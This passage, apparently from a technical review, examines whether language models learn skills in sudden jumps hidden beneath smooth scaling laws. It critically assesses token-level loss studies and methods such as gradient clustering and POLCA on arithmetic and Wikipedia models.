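Another experiment tested polygenic tasks, which depend on several quanta. Each of 32 tasks combined two hidden bits, one specific to that task and one that eight tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both bits were 1, and 1 otherwise. The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither bit, 0.5 bits for one that has learned only one, and zero for one that has learned both.

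On the task the researchers singled out, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits after the network learned the part specific to that task, around training step 750. It stayed there for more than 10,000 training steps, then fell to zero when the network learned the shared part. With two parts the drops are obvious, but the loss on a task with 50 parts could fall in 50 small drops and look gradual. Shared parts have the opposite effect, because learning one can lower the loss on eight tasks at once and so produce a larger drop in the average loss.

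Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a small transformer that they had trained to write numbers as English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They estimated how much each stage of training helped each prediction, then described these effects as a sum of parts, each of which either applied to a prediction or did not. The 13 parts they found explained about half of the variation, while 13 parts without this restriction explained three quarters or more. On-or-off quanta therefore left much of the variation unexplained, even on a task with a short list of known rules. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on large language models.

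### Gradual improvements give the same average

A smooth power law doesn't show that skills are learned in sudden jumps. Averaging many jumps can produce one, but averaging skills that improve gradually works almost as well.

Nam and colleagues' derivation of the exponent for training time needs only one property of their S-curves, which is that the loss on skill k depends on p_k·T alone. This product measures how much practice the network has had with the skill. Write ℓ(u) for the loss left on a skill after an amount of practice u. Then

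average loss = p_1·ℓ(p_1·T) + p_2·ℓ(p_2·T) + … ≈ constant × T^(−α/(α+1))

The approximation holds for large T if ℓ(u) falls faster than u^(−α/(α+1)). When it does, the shape of ℓ affects only the constant. The table compares four possible shapes, again with α = 0.4.

| Loss on a skill after practice u | Extra practice to go from 90% to 10% of the starting loss | Exponent of the average |
|---|---|---|
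| 1 until u = 1, then 0 | None | 0.29 |
| e^(−u) | 22 times as much | 0.29 |
| 1/(1 + u) | 81 times as much | 0.29 |
| (1 + u)^(−0.2) | 144,000 times as much | 0.20 |

On logarithmic axes, the averages for the sudden drop, e^(−u) and 1/(1 + u) eventually become parallel straight lines. The average for e^(−u) is 10 percent lower than the one for sudden drops, and the average for 1/(1 + u) is 15 percent higher. Fitting a scaling law adjusts the constant to the data anyway, so this difference wouldn't help anyone tell which kind of curve the individual skills follow. The average of sudden drops would look different only near the beginning, while the network was learning its first few skills. In the last row, each skill improves so slowly that its own curve sets the exponent of the average.

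*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) develops a full theory in which the parts improve gradually. In this theory, data falls into clusters, and a network can handle all the points in a cluster with the same function. Brill derives the cluster sizes from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form connected groups. When the links are just dense enough for one group to begin spreading through the whole dataset, the sizes follow a power law. This gives a ranked list of skills like the one Michaud and colleagues assumed.

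The difference is that the network learns each cluster gradually. If it devotes n_k units of capacity to cluster k, the loss on that cluster falls as n_k^(−c/d), where d is the dimension of the cluster and c depends on the type of model. In Brill's simulations c/d was one half, so removing 90 percent of a cluster's loss took 100 times as much capacity. The total loss is close to a power law even without sudden jumps.

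The exponent of the total depends on how c/d compares with α. If c/d is much larger, the network learns each cluster almost fully soon after starting on it, and the exponent is α, as in the quantization model. If c/d is much smaller, the gradual improvement within the largest clusters sets the exponent at c/d. In Brill's theory, c/d and α both equal 1 for data with many dimensions and a common type of neural network, which is on the border between the two cases. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters with a simple method that predicts each value from the nearest known example, but he trained no neural networks. The results over 50 simulated datasets matched the predicted curves well.

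When the links are denser, one cluster contains nearly the whole dataset. The network then fits a single function more and more finely instead of learning separate skills. The loss still follows a power law.

The average would be smooth with or without hidden jumps, so its smoothness isn't evidence for or against them. We therefore can't use it to judge whether a larger model will suddenly gain a new ability.

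Comparing several exponents seems more promising, because the quantization model predicts the exponent for data from the one for model size. Brill quotes two estimates for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The original fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, compared with a predicted 0.25 for data. A later reanalysis gave 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, compared with a predicted 0.26 for data, and the stated uncertainty of 0.02 is far too small to explain the gap. On Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured training-time exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, compared with a predicted 0.077. They also compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the theory.

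A better match wouldn't show that skills are learned in jumps, because skills learned gradually give the same exponents if their frequencies are the same. A poor match wouldn't rule out jumps either. If rarer quanta take up more parameters or need more examples, the exponents change even though each quantum is still learned suddenly. Minniti and colleagues also warn that a scaling curve alone can't establish the mechanism behind it.

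Splitting the average into smaller parts helps, but a part with a gradual curve could still be changing either smoothly or in many small steps. This makes the quantization model hard to refute from loss curves. Michaud and colleagues call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and they concede that a smooth underlying process "could be more parsimonious" than supposing that most tasks depend on many separate quanta.

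## Do the losses on individual tokens fall suddenly in real language models?

The most direct test is to measure the loss on each token separately. Michaud and colleagues did this for the Pythia models in 2023 to find out whether losses on ordinary text fall the way they did on their parity problems. If so, the loss on each token would stay flat as models grew and then drop at one particular size. They found some tokens like that, but the loss on most tokens fell more gradually.

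### Abrupt and gradual tokens in Pythia

The largest of the seven Pythia models has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers recorded every model's loss on the same set of about 10 million test tokens, so they could plot how the loss on any one token, with the same text before it, changed with model size. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

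In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a token whose loss falls abruptly would be monogenic, meaning that its loss depends on a single quantum, while one whose loss falls gradually would be polygenic, with several quanta each lowering the loss a little. They took the terms from genetics, where a disease such as cystic fibrosis is monogenic because it depends on a single gene. Most tokens would lie somewhere between these extremes.

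This explanation of the tokens whose losses fall gradually works only if quanta exist and larger models learn the same quanta as smaller models, plus new ones. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling may instead completely change what networks learn.

The histogram of losses for the Pythia models also lacks the two peaks that the parity experiment would produce. In that experiment, a network had either learned a subtask or not, so nearly every loss was close to zero or close to 1 bit. Two peaks would be the simplest sign of quanta, but quanta could still exist without them, because each could start and end at a different loss.

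The abrupt curves are weak evidence too, because each point on them comes from one training run. If the run at one size happened to do badly on a token and the run at the next size happened to do well, the curve would show a drop that no other pair of runs would reproduce. Even if this made only one curve in 10,000 look abrupt, there would be a thousand such curves among 10 million tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size with different seeds. If the mean loss over seeds fell smoothly, the abrupt drop in the single-run curve would have been noise.

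### Tokens that stall or get worse

Xia and colleagues had already followed single tokens through the training of the OPT models. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity across checkpoints, usually starting after the first 10 percent of training. They labelled the token "upward" or "downward" if the slope was statistically significant, and "stagnated" if it was not and the perplexity started and finished within 5 percent of its average. These rules covered only about 60 percent of tokens. Many of the others fluctuated too much to fit any label.

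Tokens whose losses had stopped improving in the model with 1.3 billion parameters had also stopped improving in the larger models. Many tokens that had stagnated in the model with 175 billion parameters were still improving in the smaller ones. Most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks, which suggests that models of every size learn the common grammatical parts of text first.

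Perplexity on some tokens rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training, while in larger models it rose and then fell again. Xia and colleagues couldn't find what these tokens had in common or explain the reversal. The falling average hid these changes, and a theory in which each token's loss only drops can't account for them.

They found a reversal in the opposite direction in whole passages of text. They generated text to which a small model would assign a higher probability than a large one by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model and sampling from what remained. The passages were grammatical but often made little sense. The smallest model's perplexity on them fell throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's fell at first and then rose. By the end of training, larger models had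 higher perplexity than smaller ones.

Xia and colleagues report no abrupt change in anything they examined. That doesn't settle whether the loss on a single token can drop suddenly, because a sudden drop and a steady decline both count as "downward" in a straight-line fit, and their plots show the perplexity of whole groups of tokens. Their most useful result here is that the groups' curves for different model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against average perplexity instead of training time. Models of different sizes therefore seem to make similar predictions when they reach the same average loss.

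### A step fitted to every token

In the largest study of single tokens, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim that losses on individual tokens usually fall suddenly. They did more than 110 training runs, which took 1,178 days of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. Most of the researchers worked at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, and they used its mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Their main models were mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

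They measured the loss on the same validation tokens along three axes.

| Axis | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 variants, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

To each token's losses they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from one level to another:

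loss at a ≈ c + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(a − τ)))

Here, a is the position on the axis, Δ is the size of the drop and c is the loss after it. The learning time τ is the point where the loss falls fastest, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. The loss goes from 10 to 90 percent of the drop over a distance of 4.4/λ along the axis. The loss on some tokens rises during training, so Wang and colleagues also allowed Δ to be negative.

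The average of all the fitted sigmoids closely followed the measured average loss. The model learned many tokens early and fewer later, and the number learned at each stage fell roughly as a power law.

They then tested whether the learning times alone could explain the slope of the average loss. They lined up all the tokens at their learning times and averaged the rates at which their losses were falling, which gave one typical pulse of learning, g. Writing p(τ) for the share of tokens with learning time τ, the calculation is

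slope of the average at a ≈ sum over all τ of p(τ)·g(a − τ)

The average should therefore fall fastest when the most tokens are near their learning times. This reconstruction closely matched the measured slope on all three axes. Wang and colleagues repeated the step-axis analysis on ordinary networks with 19 million parameters, using four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For these networks, the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the slope.

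An experiment with artificial data supports their claim that learning times shape the average curve. They trained a small transformer to work out sums, differences and products modulo 23, in expressions of ten different lengths. It learned short expressions first and long ones last. When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The architecture and training settings were standard, so standard training doesn't by itself produce the power law seen with ordinary text.

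### Would a gradual decline fit as well?

The reconstruction is weaker evidence of sudden drops than the paper's title suggests, because the equation also holds when tokens improve gradually. If the loss on every token followed the same power law from the first step, all the tokens would have the same learning time, g would be the slope of that power law, and the equation would reproduce the average perfectly without any sudden drops. A close match shows that the shape of the decline in a token's loss depends little on when it happens. Showing that the decline is sudden would also require showing that the pulses are narrow compared with the spread of learning times.

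The pulses are narrow in the published graphs, but both they and the learning times depend on the fitted sigmoids, and a sigmoid with free width can imitate a gradual decline. For example, if a token's loss falls in a straight line from 4 to 2 over 100 units of training, a sigmoid with λ = 0.01 and Δ = 8 stays within about 0.02 of that line. The sigmoid's full drop would take 439 units, more than four times the length of the run, so the fitted width would show that the decline was gradual. Similarly, a sigmoid centred well before the start of training approximates an exponential decline.

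The fitted widths are therefore the most important numbers in the study, and they are hard to interpret. The median λ was 0.313, which makes the typical drop 14 units long, but Wang and colleagues don't say what the unit is. If the unit is a checkpoint, a drop of that length is sudden in a run with 500 checkpoints but not in one with 40. The median also doesn't show how many tokens have much wider drops.

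They compared the widths across seven kinds of text. The median λ ranged from 0.264 for English factual text to 0.358 for code, so drops were about a quarter shorter on code than on English factual text. The average pulse for each kind of text had nearly the same shape as the overall one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means identical. But each of these pulses is an average over many tokens, so two kinds of text could have the same average pulse even if the pulses of single tokens varied widely within each.

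Wang and colleagues also don't report how well the sigmoids fit single tokens. They show that the curves match the average loss, but with enough tokens, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average can match closely even if most of the fits are poor. Nor do they report what share of tokens fit badly, or how many got worse. They print 50 examples from the main run, five from each tenth of the range of learning times, but they chose ones with a strong signal. Other researchers can check the rest, because the team has released its code and the losses for a million tokens.

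They have better evidence that the drops are not noise. They trained the model three times with different seeds, and in the examples they show, the same tokens dropped at similar times in all three runs. They also cite Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, as evidence that the curves for single tokens are reproducible across runs. This makes it unlikely that the clearest drops are accidents of one run, which was the main doubt about the Pythia examples, but it doesn't show that the drops are sudden, because a gradual drop can also be reproducible.

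Wang and colleagues considered the alternative that each token's loss follows its own power law, but rejected it after looking at representative curves. They don't report fitting both power laws and sigmoids to the same tokens. That comparison matters because another team reached a different conclusion about the shape in *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*. They trained OLMo-2, an openly published model, on several amounts of text and recorded the loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints. The curves were often noisy and had no obvious common shape, but power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The average followed a clean power law only when it included enough tokens.

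Both descriptions could be true, because different shapes may fit a noisy curve about equally well. A sigmoid has four adjustable numbers and a power law with a floor has three, so the sigmoid should fit slightly better even if neither is right. A fairer test would fit both to some of the checkpoints and see which better predicts the rest. Until someone does this for a random sample of tokens, the claim that the losses on most tokens fall suddenly is plausible but unproven.

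### Fixed steps or fixed proportions

Whether a drop looks sudden also depends on how its width varies with the step at which the token is learned. Wang and colleagues use the same pulse for every token and only shift it along a linear axis of training steps, so its width in steps is constant. On the usual logarithmic axis, that pulse looks broad near the start of training and very narrow near the end.

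Under the formula that Nam and colleagues derived for the learning of separate skills, by contrast, a rarer skill follows the same curve more slowly. The width of the drop is therefore a fixed proportion of the learning time, and the drop looks equally broad everywhere on a logarithmic axis. The table shows what each rule implies for later tokens, starting from a drop 14 units wide at a learning time of 20.

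| Learning time | Fixed width: start and end of the drop | Increase in training | Proportional width: start and end of the drop | Increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 to 27 | 108% | 13 to 27 | 108% |
| 100 | 93 to 107 | 15% | 65 to 135 | 108% |
| 500 | 493 to 507 | 3% | 325 to 675 | 108% |

If the width of the drop is the same for every token, the loss on tokens learned late falls suddenly. For a token with a learning time of 500, almost all of the drop happens while training grows by 3 percent. If the width is proportional to the learning time, training has to double for any token to complete its drop.

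The results favour a fixed width. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens of the 1.5-billion model into 40 groups by learning time, and the average pulses of the groups looked much alike. In the arithmetic experiment, λ showed no strong trend with learning time. Wang and colleagues also gave partly trained arithmetic models extra examples of the kind they were about to learn. The models learned more examples earlier, but the drops were no steeper. Under the formula of Nam and colleagues, more frequent practice should also make the drops steeper. Perhaps a token is learned late mostly because the network has to learn something else first, and its loss then falls as quickly as that of an early token.

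The length of the run could bias this result. A late, very wide drop won't finish before training ends, so the fit may place its learning time outside the run or treat part of the drop as the whole. When Wang and colleagues compared the order of learning in two arithmetic runs, only 5,955 of the 10,000 test examples had learning times within the observed range in both. Examples with slow, late drops are the most likely to be missing from such a comparison.

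The evidence for sudden drops is weakest for model size. The 60 variants differed in computation per token by only a factor of 12. The researchers also tuned the architecture and settings and kept the best results, so the final curve probably includes fewer than 60 sizes. Each variant was trained on 10 billion tokens, so the largest had fewer than two per parameter, compared with nearly 50 for the largest Pythia model. We can therefore learn little from these results about how losses on single tokens change between fully trained models whose sizes differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

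### Training on what the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, saved checkpoints, and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of possible training text. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from the step-2,000 checkpoint with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

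The experiment shows that learning times measured in one run can help in the next stage of training. It is much less informative about whether the losses on individual tokens fall suddenly. The loss on a passage with many learning times in the chosen interval is about to fall a lot, and training on such passages could help even if the loss on every token fell gradually.

In their second experiment, they fitted a smooth power law, instead of a sigmoid, to the loss on each passage and used it to predict how much further that loss would fall. They then trained a 290-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens and, after the first 1,000 steps, kept shifting the training mixture towards the passages with the largest predicted gains. The model reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained on a fixed mixture. So a method that treats improvement as gradual gave about the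 same speed-up as the one that used sigmoids.

Both gains are small, come from small models, and have no reported error range. The gains in the arithmetic experiment were much larger. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to examples that the model was about to learn let it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain late in training. But in that experiment the researchers knew how difficult every example was, and each example had only one answer token. In ordinary text they had to select whole passages, whose tokens are learned at many different times.

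### What a drop on one token says about an ability

Even a real and sudden drop may be too small to count as a new ability. The median drop in Wang and colleagues' study was 0.815. If they measured loss in natural logarithms, as is usual in training, a drop of that size raises the probability of the right token by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 10 to 23 percent. A model that gives the right token a 23 percent probability will often still produce a wrong one.

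A large drop in a token's loss can also come from learning something much simpler than the ability in question. For example, a model that has learned only that a number should follow "2534 + 7261 =" might raise the probability of each digit from 0.1 to 10 percent. Its loss on the correct first digit would fall by 6.6 bits, even though it couldn't add.

Xia and colleagues saw a similar effect in multiple-choice questions. As the OPT models trained, perplexity fell on the right and wrong answers together, and accuracy depended on the gap between the two. On the six tasks where accuracy jumped from one fully trained model to another, accuracy rose strongly once average perplexity fell below 8. At about the same point, the gap between right and wrong answers began to widen in the two largest models.

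A single drop in a token's loss also doesn't show that the token is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only when the model learns the last of the patterns needed to predict it, so a token that needs ten skills would still show one drop. Michaud and colleagues assume instead that each skill helps a little as it arrives, which gives several smaller drops. Fitting one sigmoid per token can't show which view is right, because the sigmoid captures only the main drop and would smooth over the others. The pattern that Michaud and colleagues found most often, improvement at several model sizes, could therefore be present in these data too.

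Learning times are more informative when researchers compare groups of tokens. On average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, those from mathematics and factual text later, and those from reasoning problems and code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones. Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needed to reach 90 percent of its full performance on a token. The more text it needed, the later it learned the token.

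These are average learning times, so they show the order in which the model learned different kinds of text, but not how quickly it learned any one of them. Even if the loss on each token falls suddenly, an ability that depends on many tokens will appear suddenly only if those losses fall at about the same time.

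## How can hidden jumps be found without knowing where to look?

An ability's effects are spread over many tokens, so researchers need to know which tokens depend on it to find a sudden gain. They can choose a skill in advance and write test questions for it. Or they can search the record of a training run for examples that improved together, without naming a skill first, and then work out what those examples have in common. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, call the first approach "top-down" and the second "bottom-up".

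### Testing a skill chosen in advance

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the athletes near the bike know", the verb has to match "athletes", not the nearer noun, "bike". They used PolyPythia, a set of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

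Accuracy averaged over all sentence types improved little until training steps 256 to 512 and then rose, more gradually in the smaller models. Accuracy on individual sentence types changed earlier and faster. At first, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", so they got singular subjects right and plural subjects wrong. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply, except when a singular noun stood between the subject and the verb. Accuracy fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models had apparently started matching the verb to the nearest noun, and the average partly hid this because some sentence types got worse as others got better.

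With ten seeds, these patterns are unlikely to be accidents of a single run, although they were less stable in the smaller models. Right-or-wrong scoring could still explain some of their sharpness, because many sentences that test the same two words could switch from wrong to right at nearly the same time.

Michaelov and Arnett knew which sentence types to separate because psychologists had studied the same errors in people for decades. Most skills have no such research to draw on, and nobody can write a test for a skill they haven't thought of.

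### Grouping examples by their loss curves

The simplest method is to take the loss on each example at every checkpoint and cluster the examples whose losses rose and fell at similar times. Clustering compares whole loss curves with one another, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted a separate sigmoid to each token's losses.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tested clustering on LEGO, an artificial task for which they already knew the skill behind every example. They trained a model ten times, each time with a different random mixture of skills, and tested it at 120 checkpoints per run, which gave 1,200 measurements for each example. Clustering on these measurements put 61 percent of the examples in the right group, compared with 38 percent for clustering on the trained model's internal representation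 of the last token.

That is a clear improvement, but 39 percent of the examples still ended up in the wrong group, even though the task was built from a short list of skills. The ten mixtures probably helped too, because a run with little practice on one skill would delay learning on all the examples that need it. A developer with a single expensive training run would not have that information.

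Loss curves can't separate two unrelated skills that a network learns at the same time. Each example also has only one loss curve, even if it depends on several skills. Michaud and colleagues suspected that most tokens in ordinary text depend on several skills.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues therefore looked inside a trained network, using a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). The gradient of the loss on a token lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If a network uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

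They computed the gradient for each token and scaled it to length 1. For each pair of scaled gradients g₁ and g₂, they then calculated

similarity = 1 − arccos(g₁·g₂)/π

The similarity between two tokens is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Spectral clustering then divided the tokens into groups with high similarity inside each group.

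The researchers applied QDG to predictions of 10,000 tokens by the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. They used only tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90 percent, reasoning that it must have some mechanism for predicting those. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. When they set the number of groups to 400, many groups had a recognisable theme. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. One group contained many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence.

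They also used the group sizes to test their theory of scaling. If skill frequencies follow a power law, a graph of group size against rank should be a straight line on logarithmic axes. The rate at which average loss fell with model size implied a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, and judged the result compatible with the theory.

The result is too imprecise to be much of a test. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to scaling exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the reducible part of the loss would take about 34 million times as many parameters, and with 0.44 it would take about five times as many. The researchers also tried QDG on their parity problems, where they had set the slope to −1.4, and recovered about −1.1. That error is larger than 0.2 and in the opposite direction to the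 gap in the Pythia result. The choice of tokens could introduce further bias, because the skills behind easy predictions may not have the same frequencies as skills in general.

QDG is also poorly suited to finding rare skills. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would contribute about one example to the sample, which isn't enough to form a group. Michaud and colleagues call the method "neither very principled nor scalable". The groups come from a single finished network, so they don't show when it learned each skill. To look for jumps, researchers would have to track each group's loss across earlier checkpoints. Developers could also use such groups in a grouped training loss.

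### Splitting one example's loss into directions

POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method from Kangaslahti and colleagues, combines gradients with the training record. It treats the network's weights as the coordinates of a point, which training moves through a space with one dimension per weight. Each training step has a part along any chosen direction, just as a walk north-east has a northward part and an eastward part. POLCA estimates how much of the change in an example's loss came from movement along each direction.

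Write θ_t for the weights at checkpoint t, L(x; θ_t) for the loss on example x, and b for a direction of length 1. The first-order formula is

credit to b ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b before the next checkpoint. Suppose they moved 0.2 units. If one example's loss falls by 3 bits per unit in that direction, its credit is −0.6 bits. If another example's loss rises by 1 bit per unit, its credit is +0.2 bits. For each combination of example and direction, the researchers add up the credits from the start of training and call the resulting curve the projected loss. Their full version adds a correction for the curvature of the loss.

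The results depend on the choice of directions. At regular checkpoints, the researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of the average loss's second derivatives, to find the direction in which that loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Sharp curvature can mean that the weights are only oscillating, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average projected loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they remove the examples whose projected loss rose and cluster the rest by their projected loss curves. Because they cluster the examples separately for each direction, one example can belong to several groups.

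They then look for what they call hidden breakthroughs. For each curve f, they find the step t at which this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

It compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps, with Δ set to 100. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these steps over its examples is later than a threshold τ, set to step 1,000, after which the average loss was nearly flat.

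This definition tests only when a curve bends most, not how large or sudden the change is, so the hidden breakthroughs it counts are not necessarily jumps. On curves of pure noise, the point of greatest bend would fall anywhere in the run, so the average for a large group in a 10,000-step run would be near step 5,000 and would count as a hidden breakthrough. As printed, the formula also picks out the end of a sudden drop in loss instead of its start, because a falling curve bends upward there, though the researchers' code may use a different sign.

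### Carrying a digit

The main experiment used a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 test sums, to test whether clustering could separate the digits that needed a carry from the column to their right. In 907 + 526, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 7 + 6 is more than 9. They computed a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50 directions, and compared several versions of the method.

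| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss change credited to single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA, first-order formula | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA, full version | 0.973 | 35.5% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
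| POLCA, checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 0.856 | 30.4% |

With exact loss curves, the program found only two groups, which partly separated the digits by position in the answer but not by whether they needed a carry. If the digits in the sums are random, about 47 percent of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so a share of 51.4 percent is hardly better than no separation. With POLCA, the purest group was 97 percent carries and contained about 74 percent of all carries, not counting outliers.

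The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because 0.973 is the best result from up to 50 directions, each with its own groups, while exact loss produced only two groups. But chance can't explain the difference. The smallest group allowed was 150 digits, and the best of 150 random groups of that size, drawn from the tens and hundreds digits, would contain about 58 percent carries.

The researchers chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this same task. They report no results for other seeds or for a second task with known skills, so 0.973 is probably an optimistic estimate.

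### What random directions recover

The random directions come closest to a null test, which shows what the method would find if the directions had no special meaning. They still produced a group that was 90 percent carries, so most of the improvement over exact loss doesn't depend on finding directions that correspond to skills.

One possible explanation is the step that removes examples whose projected loss rose. Suppose movement along some direction makes the network more likely to add 1 to a digit. The loss then falls on digits that need a carry and rises on digits that don't. Removing the examples whose loss rose leaves mostly carries, even if the network hasn't learned when a carry is needed. This would also explain why the squared slope, which doesn't distinguish rising loss from falling loss, reached only 0.664. The researchers don't test this explanation, but they could by clustering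 all the digits without removing any.

The choice of directions matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs. Their share fell from 35.5 percent to 3.1 percent with random directions, so not every noisy curve meets the definition. But Kangaslahti and colleagues think the high share is mostly due to how they chose the directions. They searched for sharp curvature throughout training, including after the average loss had flattened, so they were more likely to find late changes. The 35.5 percent therefore depends on both the network and the search, and can't be read as the share of the network's skills that arrived suddenly.

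None of these comparisons shows how often the method would report a hidden breakthrough if every skill improved gradually. A null test would apply the method to a network known to learn gradually, or to simulated curves with the same noise and no jumps. Shuffling the checkpoints isn't such a test, because the directions still came from the same training run and the projected losses kept their true order.

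### Grammar in a Wikipedia model

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 test tokens. Clustering the exact loss curves gave just two groups, one of filler tokens that pad short texts to a standard length and one of tokens that continue a noun. Neither showed a sudden change except very early in training.

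With POLCA, the researchers found groups of tokens in similar grammatical positions, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase, repeated line breaks, the word "of", and nouns that rename the noun before them. Some projected losses changed suddenly while the exact loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Along one direction, one group of noun phrases improved as another got worse. For this model, the evidence for sudden changes is a set of graphs, without a count of hidden breakthroughs.

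Nobody had a list of correct skills for Wikipedia text, so the researchers labelled the groups afterwards. A program identified the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. It gave a group a simple label if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70 percent of the group at any of these four positions. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten examples nearest the centre of a group and refined its label by hand.

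Random groups of tokens would rarely pass this test, because no two parts of speech make up 70 percent of ordinary text. So the tokens in a group have something in common, but it may not be a skill. Repeated line breaks form a group along at least three directions, which suggests that a direction doesn't correspond neatly to one thing the model learned. The labels are also loose, since the paper's text describes one group as predictions of "to" and "from", while the label beside the graph lists "from" and "the".

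The labelling can find only groups with a simple grammatical pattern, so the researchers expect that they missed other skills. For instance, a group of tokens that all depended on the same chain of reasoning could contain many parts of speech and get no label.

### A jump in one direction or in an ability?

Projected loss can change suddenly even if the model didn't suddenly get better at anything, because the credits for different directions can cancel. If the loss on an example falls by 0.1 bits, one direction might get a credit of −1 bit while the others together get +0.9 bits. Any smooth curve can be split into abrupt parts that cancel in this way, so a sudden change along one direction may reflect how the loss was split more than how the model learned.

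The loss on polygenic examples, which depend on several skills, can look gradual even if the network learns each skill suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues reasonably suggest that splitting the loss could recover the separate jumps. This requires each skill to correspond to movement along one fixed direction. They acknowledge that a direction may mix several concepts, and that non-perpendicular directions might separate them better.

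A more direct test would be to undo a trained network's movement along the "carry" direction and check whether it then failed on carries while doing everything else as well as before. Researchers could also write new sums that isolate carrying and check whether performance on them jumps when the projected loss does. Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither test. They did split the exact loss by hand into digits with and without a carry, and the curves were not clearly different. That result is hard to interpret, because a network that hasn't learned when to carry would assign less probability to the correct answer for both kinds of digit, and learning when to carry would improve both at once.

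A jump that appears only in projected loss is at most a reason for someone worried about an unexpected new ability to write a test. If performance on that test also jumps, the search has found a sudden change that the average loss hid. If performance improves gradually, the model's users would not have noticed anything sudden.

### Cost and replication

POLCA takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient for every test token at every checkpoint. Following 5,000 digits at 500 checkpoints takes 2.5 million gradients, even for a network thousands of times smaller than a typical large language model. The checkpoints also have to be close together, since the first-order formula is accurate only when the slope of the loss hardly changes between them. With a larger model, researchers might have to use fewer checkpoints, which would make the curves less accurate and the groups harder to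 find.

Finding the Hessian directions takes extra computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions requiring less computation would probably work nearly as well, citing the purity of the groups they got from other choices. But with random directions, which require the least computation, the method lost more than nine tenths of the hidden breakthroughs it is meant to find.

The method also can't compare models of different sizes, because no direction in one model's weights has a counterpart in the other's. Most reports of emergent abilities make such comparisons.

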